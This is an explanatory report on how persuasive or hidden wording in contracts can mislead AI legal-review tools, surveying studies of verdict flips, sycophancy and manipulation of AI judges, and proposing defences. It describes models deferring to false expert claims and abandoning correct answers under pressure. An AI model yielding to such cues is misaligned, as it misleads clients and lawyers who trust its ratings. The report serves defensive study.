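# Defences against stylistic manipulation of AI-assisted legal review

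## How AI reviews contracts and how wording can mislead it

In AI-assisted contract review, a language model finds, summarises and rates clauses in a contract before or alongside a human reader. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions about a document that a user gives it. Companies sign far more supply agreements, software subscriptions and confidentiality agreements than their lawyers can read closely, so a quick, cheap first reading is attractive. *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites a survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of general counsel (the heads of companies' legal departments) said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Identifying contract clauses was among the most common uses, at 63%.

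The AI tool's first reading of a contract guides the lawyer's second reading. A lawyer with an hour will spend it on the clauses the tool marked red. If a drafter can reword one of those clauses so that the tool marks it green, without changing what the clause does, the other side may never look at it properly.

### From the file to the memo

Suppose a customer pays a supplier 10,000 a month for a service, on the supplier's standard contract. One clause caps the supplier's liability at three months' fees, so the supplier has to pay at most 30,000 if it breaks the contract. If a serious breach then costs the customer 400,000, the customer recovers 30,000 and bears the remaining 370,000. A review tool should warn the customer about this cap before anyone signs.

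Software first extracts the text from the file. With a PDF, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system also turns each page into an image and gives the model both the image and the text. With Word files and PDFs of more than 100 pages, the model gets only the extracted text, as Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* explains. This text may not match what a person sees. For example, white letters on a white page are invisible to a reader but appear in the extracted text like any other words.

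Next, the tool has to separate the clauses. Some tools split the contract into pieces, while others keep it whole and look up the section on each topic. Verified Skill's *Vendor Agreement Review*, a copy of instructions that Anthropic released as open source, has the model read the whole agreement once to identify the parties, price and term, and then review it topic by topic.

The topics come from the client's playbook, a document in which the company's lawyers set out the terms they want, the fallbacks they will accept and the terms they always refuse. The tool quotes the contract, puts the playbook position next to it and describes the gap. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing. If the customer's playbook sets a preferred cap of twelve months' fees and a fallback of six, a cap of three is a deviation, which the tool can spot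 by comparing two numbers. When there is no playbook, an older set of instructions, Anthropic's *contract-review*, has the model use "widely-accepted commercial standards" and label the review accordingly. The model then has no figure to compare with the three months and must judge for itself what is normal.

The model then assigns a risk rating. Anthropic's *Legal*, a product page, describes green, yellow and red flags. The vendor-agreement instructions use four levels tied to the playbook, so that "critical" covers terms on the never-accept list and "high" covers terms outside the fallback range. For liability caps, they require the model to state whether the cap covers all losses or only direct ones, quote the exact words that fix the sum, list the claims that fall outside the cap, and compare each point with the playbook. The exact words matter because a "12-month cap" could refer to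 fees already paid, fees payable in the current period or fees under the current order, and these can differ by a factor of ten. These steps leave the model less room to rely on a general impression than a bare request to assess the risks would.

Finally, the tool writes a memo for the lawyer. The memo opens with two sentences on whether the client can sign, then lists the problems by severity, proposes replacement wording and names the person who has to approve. It also labels legal citations by origin. Citations the model recalled from its training are marked for verification, and the instructions give them priority for checking. A citation from the other side's draft is labelled "user provided" instead, so a real but irrelevant authority in that draft would not get this priority. Anthropic does, however, advise that licensed attorneys review all output.

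### How the tools are scored

Most published tests cover only the early part of this process. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 102 commercial contracts, with 4,128 questions in 41 risk categories such as governing law, non-compete clauses and caps on liability. The contracts and correct answers came from CUAD, a collection of real contracts from the American public filing system for companies. Trained law students, supervised by lawyers, had marked the relevant passages. Each model received the full contract and one question at a time, and had to copy out the sentences that answered it or reply that there was no related clause. For about 70% of the questions, the correct reply was that there was none.

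The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's reported clauses that were really there, and recall is the share of the real clauses that the model quoted in full. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.644 on F1 and 0.678 on F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. Together, these scores imply a recall of about 0.70, which means the model missed or cut short roughly three in ten of the clauses it should have found.

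Liu and colleagues added a measure of overlap between the model's quotation and the correct one, which penalises a model for quoting too much of the contract. They also measured how often a model wrongly replied that there was no related clause, and the rate ranged from zero to 31%. Average scores hide large differences between categories. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law but close to zero on "uncapped liability", the category for clauses that leave a party's liability without a limit.

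Newer models do better at this kind of work. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a comparison on a different and smaller test of 24 contracts, reports F1 scores of 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.817 for Claude Opus 4.6. CUAD is still a standard benchmark. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses it as one of its tests of contract understanding.

But a high score on CUAD would give the customer very little information about how a model handles a contract worded to mislead. CUAD's question about the clause in the example is whether the contract caps liability. It does, so a model gets full marks for copying out the right sentence, whether it would rate a cap of three months' fees as dangerous or normal. Each contract also appears in only one wording, so the score cannot show whether a different wording would have changed the answer. And CUAD dates from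 2021, when people drafting contracts had little reason to think about how a language model would read them.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) comes closer to the problem of misleading wording. It is a benchmark that tests whether models notice ten kinds of flaw deliberately planted in the legal content of contracts. The paper argues that developers have optimised models for fluency and have not trained them to detect such flaws. Stylistic manipulation changes a contract's wording but leaves its legal content the same, so a model could be good at detecting planted flaws and still be misled by wording, or the reverse.

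### The same cap in different words

Now suppose the supplier sends a second version of the contract. The cap is still three months' fees, but the drafter has added a phrase about accepted market practice, a reference to Restatement (Second) of Contracts section 205, and a statement that the parties are sophisticated and dealt at arm's length, meaning as independent businesses each looking after its own interests. The Restatement is a respected summary of American contract law that courts often follow, although it is not a statute. Robert Nogacki, a Polish attorney, discusses the same reference in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an article on the website of his law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. He points out that section 205 concerns good faith in performing and enforcing a contract and has nothing to do with liability caps.

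The customer who loses 400,000 still faces a cap of 30,000, because the cap is the same in both versions of the operative text, the part of a contract that sets rights, duties, amounts, conditions and deadlines. The drafter has added only surface cues, which are features of wording, citation, length, position or layout that can shift a reader's verdict without changing the text's legal effect. The statement about the parties doesn't fit this definition neatly, because in some legal systems it can affect whether a court will enforce the cap. The market-practice phrase and the Restatement reference are also authority cues, meaning surface cues that invoke a court, statute, expert or standard practice.

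Nogacki sorts the ways of influencing an AI reader into four kinds, running from the crudest to the hardest to detect:

- A hidden command is an order to the software, placed in hidden text: text in a file that software reads but a person looking at the page does not see. Courts in Connecticut and Brazil have already penalised people for it.
- A hidden preference sits in the same places but takes the form of a wish about the outcome. It fits in with the task that the user has set, so the model meets no obvious conflict between the user's instruction and the document's.
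- A visible preference is an ordinary sentence in the contract that recommends a way of looking at a clause. Nogacki admits that nobody has tested this on contracts in a controlled experiment, and he calls it a hypothesis.
- A visible signal makes no request. It may be a citation, a consensus phrase or a statement about the circumstances of the deal, or just the length of a clause or its place in the document.

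This is a practitioner's scheme, not a research finding, and its categories can overlap. A sentence about market practice can be a recommendation or a signal, depending on how the drafter phrases it. The scheme is useful mainly because the categories need different remedies. Anyone can find hidden text by inspecting the file's text layer, but this does not help with the supplier's second version, where every added word is visible.

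Visible cues are also often written in good faith. Many caps do follow market practice, and lawyers used such phrases long before language models existed. The supplier's drafter may have copied all three additions from an old template without considering AI review, and the effect on the tool would be the same. So a defence that depends on proving bad intent will miss many of the cases that matter to the customer.

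### Why a model may rate the two versions differently

Wording can mislead a model partly because the user's request and the contract arrive as one stream of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A database engine can keep commands strictly separate from stored data, so that nothing a stranger types into a form will run as a command. Language models enforce no such boundary and predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

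Developers try to train models to separate instructions from data. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training that teaches models to give priority to the most trusted of several sources of instructions. That should help against a hidden command, but it is much less clear that it helps with the supplier's second version, which contains no instruction to disobey. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would treat the Restatement reference as data, and the user has asked it to judge the data. The market-practice phrase can influence the model most when the client has no playbook, because the model then has to apply accepted commercial standards, and the clause itself states that the cap meets them.

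Wording can also mislead a model because of how it was trained. Once a model can predict text, developers tune it with human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Few people check every reference before they pick, so they can choose an answer because it looks well supported.

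There is decent evidence that people favour answers with citations even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, and answers with more citations tended to win. They also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 of the conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with voters' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, however, and voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

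Training can also exaggerate a slight human preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon, and compared reward models' choices with people's. When the feature was jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked that answer only 54.4% of the time.

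*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) had four models judge 12,249 pairs of scientific answers. A wider spread of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points with the models, against about 2 with human researchers, although the models could not open any of the sources. A larger number of citations did not help, and one model marked answers down heavily for it. This bias is also hard to train away. *BiasReducer* (2026) still tests reward models for a bias towards authority, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure to others.

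All of these studies concern answers to questions. It is an inference, though a reasonable one, that a model that has learned to favour well-supported answers will also treat well-supported clauses as safer. The effects measured on legal texts vary a good deal from model to model. Nogacki once argued that every reassuring word mathematically draws the model's attention away from the words that signal risk. This explanation is popular, but he has since withdrawn it as overstated.

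### Four proposed defences

Opinions differ on which check to rely on most. Some would make the tool justify every rating from the operative text, so that it judges a cap of three months' fees by the size of the cap. Others would test the tool by giving it the same clause in different words and counting how often the rating changes. Another option is to remove hidden text, and perhaps decorative wording, before the model processes the document. Others would look up every cited authority at its source. A brief look at section 205, for example, would show that it does not support the cap.

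## How far surface cues change AI legal judgments

Each of these defences takes time or money, and how much a company should spend on them depends on how often surface cues change a verdict. Researchers usually measure this with a flip rate, the share of paired inputs on which the tool's verdict changes. Suppose a tool would correctly mark 100 liability caps red, but the drafters add a reassuring phrase to all of them. If the phrase turns one cap green, an occasional spot check is probably enough, but if it turns 35 green, the lawyer can place little trust in a green rating.

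Published estimates range from almost no effect to a changed verdict in every case. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers changed, what the models had to decide and how hard the decision was.

### Verdicts that follow the framing

*AFL-Law* (2026), a workshop paper by Chehak Malhotra and Aviral Dawar, reports the highest figure, based on 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. Models first judged each case from a neutral presentation, then judged it again with either a legally irrelevant expert cue favouring one side or the whole case framed in one side's favour.

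The expert cue changed the verdict in 37% of cases for Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4. Favourable framing had a much larger effect, changing GPT-5.4's verdict in 71% of cases and Grok 4-20-R's in all of them. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer didn't lower its rate, which rose to 76%, although a difference of five cases in a hundred could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models in the first half of 2026 and is now a generation old, while Llama 4 dates from 2025.

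These are large effects on fairly recent models, but they probably overstate the risk from a phrase in a contract. Cases tend to reach a supreme court because both sides have reasonable arguments, so a small influence can change the result. Framing a whole case is also a much bigger intervention than adding a sentence to one clause, since it can alter which facts stand out. The expert cue more closely resembles the supplier's Restatement reference, and it changed about a third of verdicts in the two models with the highest rates. Some of those changes may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently across runs.

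*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026), by Devadiga and Lakshman, covers material closer to contract review. Its 180 questions on American law include bar-exam problems and items on real contract clauses. After a model answered, the tester disputed the answer with rhetoric that had no legal support. Across 6,305 such exchanges, models abandoned initially correct answers 62.1% of the time. On four-option questions, they switched 49.6% of the time to the wrong answer the tester had suggested.

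Some models that resisted claims of professional authority still abandoned their answers when challenged in other ways. The model that best resisted people claiming to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the tester simply disagreed. Another model ranked second-safest on a standard test with authority claims, but it kept its correct answer through a series of challenges on fewer than 7% of questions. A vendor who tests a tool only against claimed credentials could therefore pick the wrong model.

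Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses to begin with. The models got between 60.0% and 68.9% right at the first attempt. A model that can solve half the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest would average 62.5%, and one in five of its correct answers would be luck. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of eight models and 103,939 replies on general questions, supports this explanation. On hard questions, most concessions came from models that could not reliably solve the problem, and models that could solve it rarely abandoned the correct answer.

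The pressure in both studies also came from the user, whom developers train models to respond to, whereas the supplier's drafter is not in the conversation. In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Nogacki accepts that it is only an inference that a model which defers to its user will also defer to a document's author. Deference to the user could even help the customer. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated legal consultations, found that models start from the client's account of a dispute and then find law to support it. A customer who tells the tool that the cap looks worrying might therefore get a harsher rating, whatever the drafter wrote about market practice.

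### Misleading documents

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) put the misleading material in the documents instead. They used a language model to generate 1,127 four-option questions about how European Union legal acts affect one another, such as whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one. Seven models answered from memory, then with the relevant legal documents, and then with altered versions of those documents.

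The alterations changed when a rule applied, whom or what it covered, or how it related to other rules, or they added distracting material. None of them stated a wrong answer outright, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading. The researchers ran the same comparison on medical exam questions. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true documents | Law, misleading documents | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, true documents | Medicine, misleading documents |
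|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

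When given misleading documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on law questions, so the documents were steering them to wrong answers. Altering only a fifth of the passages was enough to reduce GPT-OSS 20B's score to 35.7%, compared with 53.9% when it had no documents at all.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that law is more vulnerable than medicine because legal truth depends heavily on which authority applies. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. When the documents were misleading, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law. The apparent gap comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models, which still got more than half of the medical questions right.

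The paper also concludes that larger models are easier to mislead. Within a model family, however, size made little difference. The two GPT-OSS models were 13.7% and 13.4% accurate on law with misleading documents, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. Part of the apparent effect comes from how the paper measures it. Its Citation Sycophancy Index is 1 − (G − M) ÷ (1 − M), where G is accuracy with genuine documents and M is accuracy with misleading ones. This simplifies to (1 − G) ÷ (1 − M), the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with misleading ones, and a lower value counts as worse. A model can therefore get a worse score by making fewer mistakes with genuine documents. GPT-OSS 120B has error rates of 7.5% with genuine documents and 86.6% with misleading ones, which gives an index of 0.09. Llama's rates are 32.0% and 68.2%, which give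 0.47. Llama resisted the misleading documents somewhat better, but most of its advantage on the index comes from its many errors with the genuine ones.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small. More importantly, the alterations were not surface cues, because they changed what the documents said about the law. A contract reviewer is supposed to take the contract's terms as given, including a cap set at three months' fees. The study is better evidence of how models handle false claims about the law. If the supplier's draft misdescribed section 205 as supporting liability caps, a model without the real text would have to reject that claim from memory, and these models were bad at doing so.

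The same paper also tested format changes on legal exam questions, using the two models with the best recall. Average accuracy changed by about six percentage points at most when the researchers renumbered the answer options, removed their labels, moved the right answer to the end, or asked for the wrong answers instead. Accuracy fell by 18 to 36 points when they removed the question or replaced the right option with "none of the provided options is correct". The last two changes expose models that rely on patterns in the options, which is a weakness in exam scores, but they have no obvious counterpart in a contract. The changes that most resemble a new layout had fairly little effect.

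### What makes a cue persuasive

In November 2026, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested whether AI judges are harder to mislead when they can check the facts for themselves (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026). The judges decided whether another AI system had completed a task, mostly in software, and could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that it had failed or succeeded. They ran each case three times with the sentence and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts, which removes much of the noise.

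The sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, and Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the expert.

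Brown and colleagues then varied the sentence to see which parts mattered, using Sonnet 4.6 and a task where the judge had to identify errors. Stating that an error was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for one. Confident wording worked better than hesitant wording, and attributing the note to a domain expert worked better than attributing it to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as meaningless filler of the same length.

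On this evidence, the supplier's claim that the cap reflects accepted market practice is the sentence to worry about in the second version, because it is worded as a confident statement of fact and appeals to the whole industry.

Two other results suggest a weaker effect in contracts. The cue had roughly half as much influence in the middle of the record as in the judge's instructions, and a contract phrase sits in the middle of the material under review. In four of the five sets of tasks, cues towards success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than cues towards failure, and a supplier would use cues towards success because it wants the tool to approve the clause. However, judges seemed to change their verdicts less often where they could run a decisive test, and no such test can show whether a cap is acceptable, so contract review may be more vulnerable in this respect.

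The cues were sometimes useful. When Sonnet was initially wrong, a cue pointing the other way corrected it 30% of the time. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut corrections from 30% to 12%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful flips only to 16%. The researchers designed these remedies knowing what kind of cue they were defending against, so a company facing unknown wording should expect them to work less well. It should also expect a tool told to distrust every claim about market practice to discard some useful information, since many of those claims are true.

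Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had models grade solutions to maths problems, where, unlike in the legal studies, persuasive wording can't bear on the right answer. They added seven kinds of persuasion to otherwise identical solutions: appeals to majority opinion, consistency, flattery, reciprocity, pity, authority and identity. Scores for wrong solutions rose by up to 8% on average, and the appeal to consistency had the largest effect. Combining techniques increased the effect, larger models were not much more resistant, and prompts designed to counter the bias did not eliminate it.

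An 8% increase in a score is not comparable to a 37% flip rate, because a modest increase changes a verdict only if the score was already near the threshold. The models are also more than a year old. But the supplier's draft combines at least two of these techniques, majority opinion and authority, and Hwang and colleagues give some reason to expect the combination to work better than either alone.

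### When irrelevant wording changes almost nothing

The best contrary evidence comes from decisions that follow a rule. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose credit score is 672 when the rule requires 680, so the right decision is to refuse. One version adds a vivid story of hardship and danger, while another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a topic such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700, which should change the refusal to an approval. Chun and Elkins wrote 162 prompts of this kind, covering healthcare, finance and education, and gave them to eight models.

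The hardship stories made almost no difference. Chun and Elkins report an effect of 0.003 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in similar research on people. If half of all applicants would normally succeed, an effect of 0.3 would raise that share to about 65%, while an effect of 0.003 would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The result held when they removed the instruction to ignore such stories, and a story placed among the facts of the case produced no statistically significant change. In *Judge AI* (2026), the models also disregarded sympathy for a party, which influenced human judges.

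This result does not show that models ignore irrelevant text in general. Hardship stories differ from authority cues, and Chun and Elkins cite other work in which naming the source of a text changed how models evaluated it. Seven of their eight models also obeyed a blunt instruction to approve the application regardless. The type of decision probably protected the models from the stories, since the models only had to recognise that 672 is below 680.

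*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* fitted a statistical model to predict when a language model would yield, then removed one factor at a time to compare their importance. Removing the type of task reduced the fit by 0.485 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.139 for the model family and only 0.009 for the pressure tactic. The language models conceded firmly established facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's preference on personal choices in 77.0%.

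The playbook therefore matters more to the customer than the drafter's exact phrase. Checking a three-month cap against a six-month fallback is close to the credit-score case, while deciding without a playbook whether three months is acceptable is closer to a matter of opinion. No one has yet measured how much a playbook reduces the effect of a market-practice phrase on a tool's judgment, but a large reduction would help explain why the published results differ so much.

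The effect of surface cues also varies by model. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* gave three leading models expert descriptions of legal problems and versions worded as ordinary people might describe them. One model was almost unaffected, while another got steadily worse as the language became less expert. Some rewordings improved the answers because a distressed description happened to emphasise the relevant fact, and a raw flip rate would count those improvements as failures.

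### Why close cases flip most

A 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues helps to explain these results. They showed models two answers to a question, added a fake reference to the weaker one, and recorded how often the models changed their preference. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the fake reference changed GPT-4's preference in only 4 to 9% of cases when one answer was clearly better. When the answers were close in quality, it changed GPT-4's preference in 40% of cases and Claude 3 Opus's in 55%.

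These models are now very old, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern should last longer because it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a tool in effect gives each clause a risk score out of 100 and marks everything at 60 or above red, and a market-practice phrase lowers the score by 5. An outrageous cap that scores 90 drops to 85 and stays red, while a cap that scores 63 drops to 58 and loses its red flag.

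A flip rate depends on the clauses in the test as well as on the tool. Imagine 100 clauses, of which 10 are close calls that flip 40% of the time and 90 are clear cases that flip 5% of the time. The overall rate is 8.5%. If the test contained only the close calls, the rate for the same tool and cue would be 40%. So a company can't apply a rate measured on supreme court cases to routine confidentiality agreements.

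Nogacki concludes that the most dangerous clauses are borderline ones, such as a cap that is "a little too low". A skilled drafter can negotiate a term down until it is barely acceptable, and the surrounding language can then change the tool's rating.

One objection is that surface cues shouldn't cost the customer much if they only change judgments on borderline clauses. For example, if the playbook accepts a cap of six months' fees and the tool lets through a cap of five, the customer loses at most 10,000 of cover, which is unwelcome but not serious.

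The objection holds when the line reflects the customer's real interests. But a clause can be a close call for the model and still cost the customer a lot. Without a playbook, the model may find three months low but not extraordinary, and the customer in the example would still bear most of the loss. A playbook helps by setting the line to suit the customer's needs.

### Persuasion by argument and persuasion by style

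A changed verdict is not always a mistake. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from the premise that a judge should be open to persuasion by good legal arguments. A judge who never changes their mind is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the more skilful advocate. It is difficult to tell whether a verdict changed because of a good legal argument or because of skilful advocacy.

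Suttle and Lillis use 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The dissents suggest that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about these cases. Some models act as advocates, writing arguments of varying quality for each side, and others act as judges. If a judge model's decision changes with the advocate while the facts and law stay the same, the argument has influenced it. Suttle and Lillis then ask how much of that influence comes from the argument's legal content and how much from its rhetorical form. Only the influence of rhetorical form is relevant to the worry about surface cues.

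The same distinction applies to contracts. Suppose the supplier's draft explains that the monthly fee is 40% below the standard price because the customer accepts a low cap. If this is true, it is a good reason to rate the cap less harshly. The sentence "This clause reflects a balanced allocation of risk" gives no such reason. A test that counted both sentences as manipulation would exaggerate the threat, and a tool that ignored both would give worse advice. In court the other side answers the argument, which is a safeguard that contract review lacks because the supplier's draft contains only the supplier's case.

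Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work in which larger models and models built for reasoning were harder to persuade. By contrast, *AFL-Law* and Hwang et al. found that extra reasoning or size gave little protection. The tasks are different enough that both results may be right. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that the next model will solve the problem or make it worse.

A useful tool needs both invariance and change alignment. Invariance is the share of legally irrelevant changes that leave the verdict the same, and change alignment is the share of legally material changes that alter it correctly. A tool that gave every clause the same verdict would have perfect invariance but would be useless. In Chun and Elkins's experiment, the models responded correctly to a changed fact in 82.2% of cases, so their stability did not come from ignoring all changes.

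*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides the best evidence that models respond to the substance of real contracts. Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated clause from each of three contracts, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked people and models to choose the clause's effect from four options. Six leading models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for the lawyers who took part. On 119 other commercial contracts, the same models scored 87%.

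Arbel and Hoffman then rewrote the three contracts to reverse their commercial direction, so that a contract favouring the buyer now favoured the seller. Accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 68% when the models saw only a contract's title. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that the models' predictions moved with the text, but also call the models "excessively obstinate" on the reversed contracts. In the 119 contracts, accuracy was 93.6% when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule and 59.8% when it went against it.

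The models do use the particular terms of a deal, but their predictions are strongly biased towards what a normal deal would contain. Their use of the terms is somewhat reassuring, because it means they do more than react to tone. Phrases that describe an unusual clause as normal are still a risk, since they reinforce the bias towards normal terms. The comparison with review tools is limited because Arbel and Hoffman hid the clause and asked models to predict it, while a review tool can read it.

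Models did badly on one of their questions even though no one had tried to manipulate them. A bottle manufacturer wanted payment for surplus stock, and the hidden clause allowed it to charge current market prices or the cost of materials plus storage. In the 84 runs where the model correctly answered that payment was due, it never chose the right price, and in 81 it chose the price listed in the first section of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman think the prominence of this price drew the models away from the right answer.

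### The missing experiment on contracts

No one appears to have published a controlled test of visible persuasive wording in real contracts. Nogacki would have good reason to cite one but reports none. The closest legal studies apply pressure through the user's messages or change the substance of the documents rather than their style.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would take real clauses, including plenty of borderline ones, and have current models rate each clause with and without a market-practice phrase. They would repeat each rating several times to measure the noise, and run the comparison with and without a playbook. A legally trained reviewer would have to confirm that the added phrase did not change the operative text's effect.

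Until someone does this, any flip rate for contract review is a guess. The indirect evidence justifies low-effort precautions, especially for clauses that the tool rates against a general idea of market practice. It is much too weak to show that a third of all risky clauses would pass unnoticed.

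## The case for requiring reasons tied to the contract's text

In the studies so far, models' answers hardly changed when they could compare a number with a rule, but changed much more when they had to judge what was reasonable. One possible defence is to make the review of every clause as similar as possible to the mortgage decision. For example, before rating the liability cap, the tool would have to quote the words that set it, state what they could cost the customer and give the best argument for the opposite rating.

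Requiring reasons tied to the contract's text limits the grounds a tool can give for its rating. A phrase about accepted market practice sets no amount or deadline, so it cannot support a rating that must rest on operative text. The requirement also makes the rating easier to check. A lawyer given only a green rating must either trust the tool or redo the review, but comparing a quotation and a sum with the contract takes about a minute.

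### The procedure on the liability cap

Suppose the supplier's clause reads: "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim." In a second sentence, the supplier states that this limit reflects accepted market practice. If the user asks whether the clause is fair, the model has to form a general impression, which that statement can influence.

The procedure replaces that question with closed questions, which have a definite answer in the text, such as whether the contract limits the supplier's liability, by what formula, and which claims fall outside the limit. Liu and colleagues used questions of this kind in *ContractEval*. *LegalDrill* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in small models, prompts the model to cite the relevant clause, explain its effect on the answer and finish with yes or no.

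Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, match the follow-up question to the kind of claim. For a number, they ask whether the figure appears word for word in the contract or whether the model substituted a common value. For an obligation, they ask whether the answer kept the difference between "shall" and "may" and included every exception. Across 510 contracts and four models, when a model had correctly found a numeric clause, it got the content wrong between 66.8% and 74.3% of the time. They attribute this partly to the models' bias toward usual amounts, such as caps of $5 million or $10 million. The true error rate may be lower, because an AI judge marked the answers very strictly and no lawyer checked its marks.

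Next, the tool has to quote the words it relies on, and ordinary software searches the contract for them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives a workable rule. The software standardises spacing, dashes and quotation marks, then accepts a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. It drops any assertion without a valid quotation, and no model can override the rule.

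The search would accept the sentence about market practice too, because it is in the contract. So the tool also needs a rule that only operative text can support a rating, and somebody has to enforce it. Enforcement is fairly easy for a liability cap, because a sentence can't support a rating unless it helps to calculate the sum or determine which claims the cap covers.

When the consequence depends on a numerical comparison, *Do More Roles* requires the comparison to list every input with its quoted value and period. Here the inputs are a monthly fee of 10,000 from the price schedule and three months from the cap, which give 30,000. The calculation also shows that the clause counts fees *paid*, which a general reading could miss. If the supplier causes the loss after one month, the cap may be only 10,000.

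Finally, the tool states the best case for the supplier and what would change the rating. The price might be lower because of the cap, or another clause might exempt data breaches from it. If the playbook's fallback is six months' fees, the rating would change once the cap reached 60,000. Below that the clause is red, and software can assign that rating by comparing the cap with the fallback.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a system that bases its verdict on the recorded findings. If the model's closing explanation disagrees with them, the software logs the disagreement and keeps the verdict. Brown and colleagues saw Claude judges reverse late in favour of a supposed expert, which this design would block. Telling a judge to cite evidence did little to prevent these reversals.

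### What the quotation check can establish

An exact text search rejects many genuine quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of models against professional codes of ethics, an AI judge had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. An exact search found only 62% of its 1,343 quotations. In 288 cases the judge had left out formatting symbols, and in 133 it had shortened or reordered the words. Only 85 quotations were absent from the answers. A contract tool should accept quotations with missing formatting symbols, but it should be much stricter about missing words, because a shortened quotation can omit a "not" or an "except".

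Models also differ in how accurately they quote contracts. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ContractNLI, a collection of confidentiality agreements. The models had to decide whether each agreement supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 fixed statements. GPT-5.2 was right 80.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77.1%. But where the agreement contained evidence, all the quotations in an answer matched the text exactly for only 48.7% of GPT-5.2's answers, compared with 70.9% of Sonnet's. A firm choosing between them on accuracy alone would therefore pick GPT-5.2, even though its reasons were harder to check.

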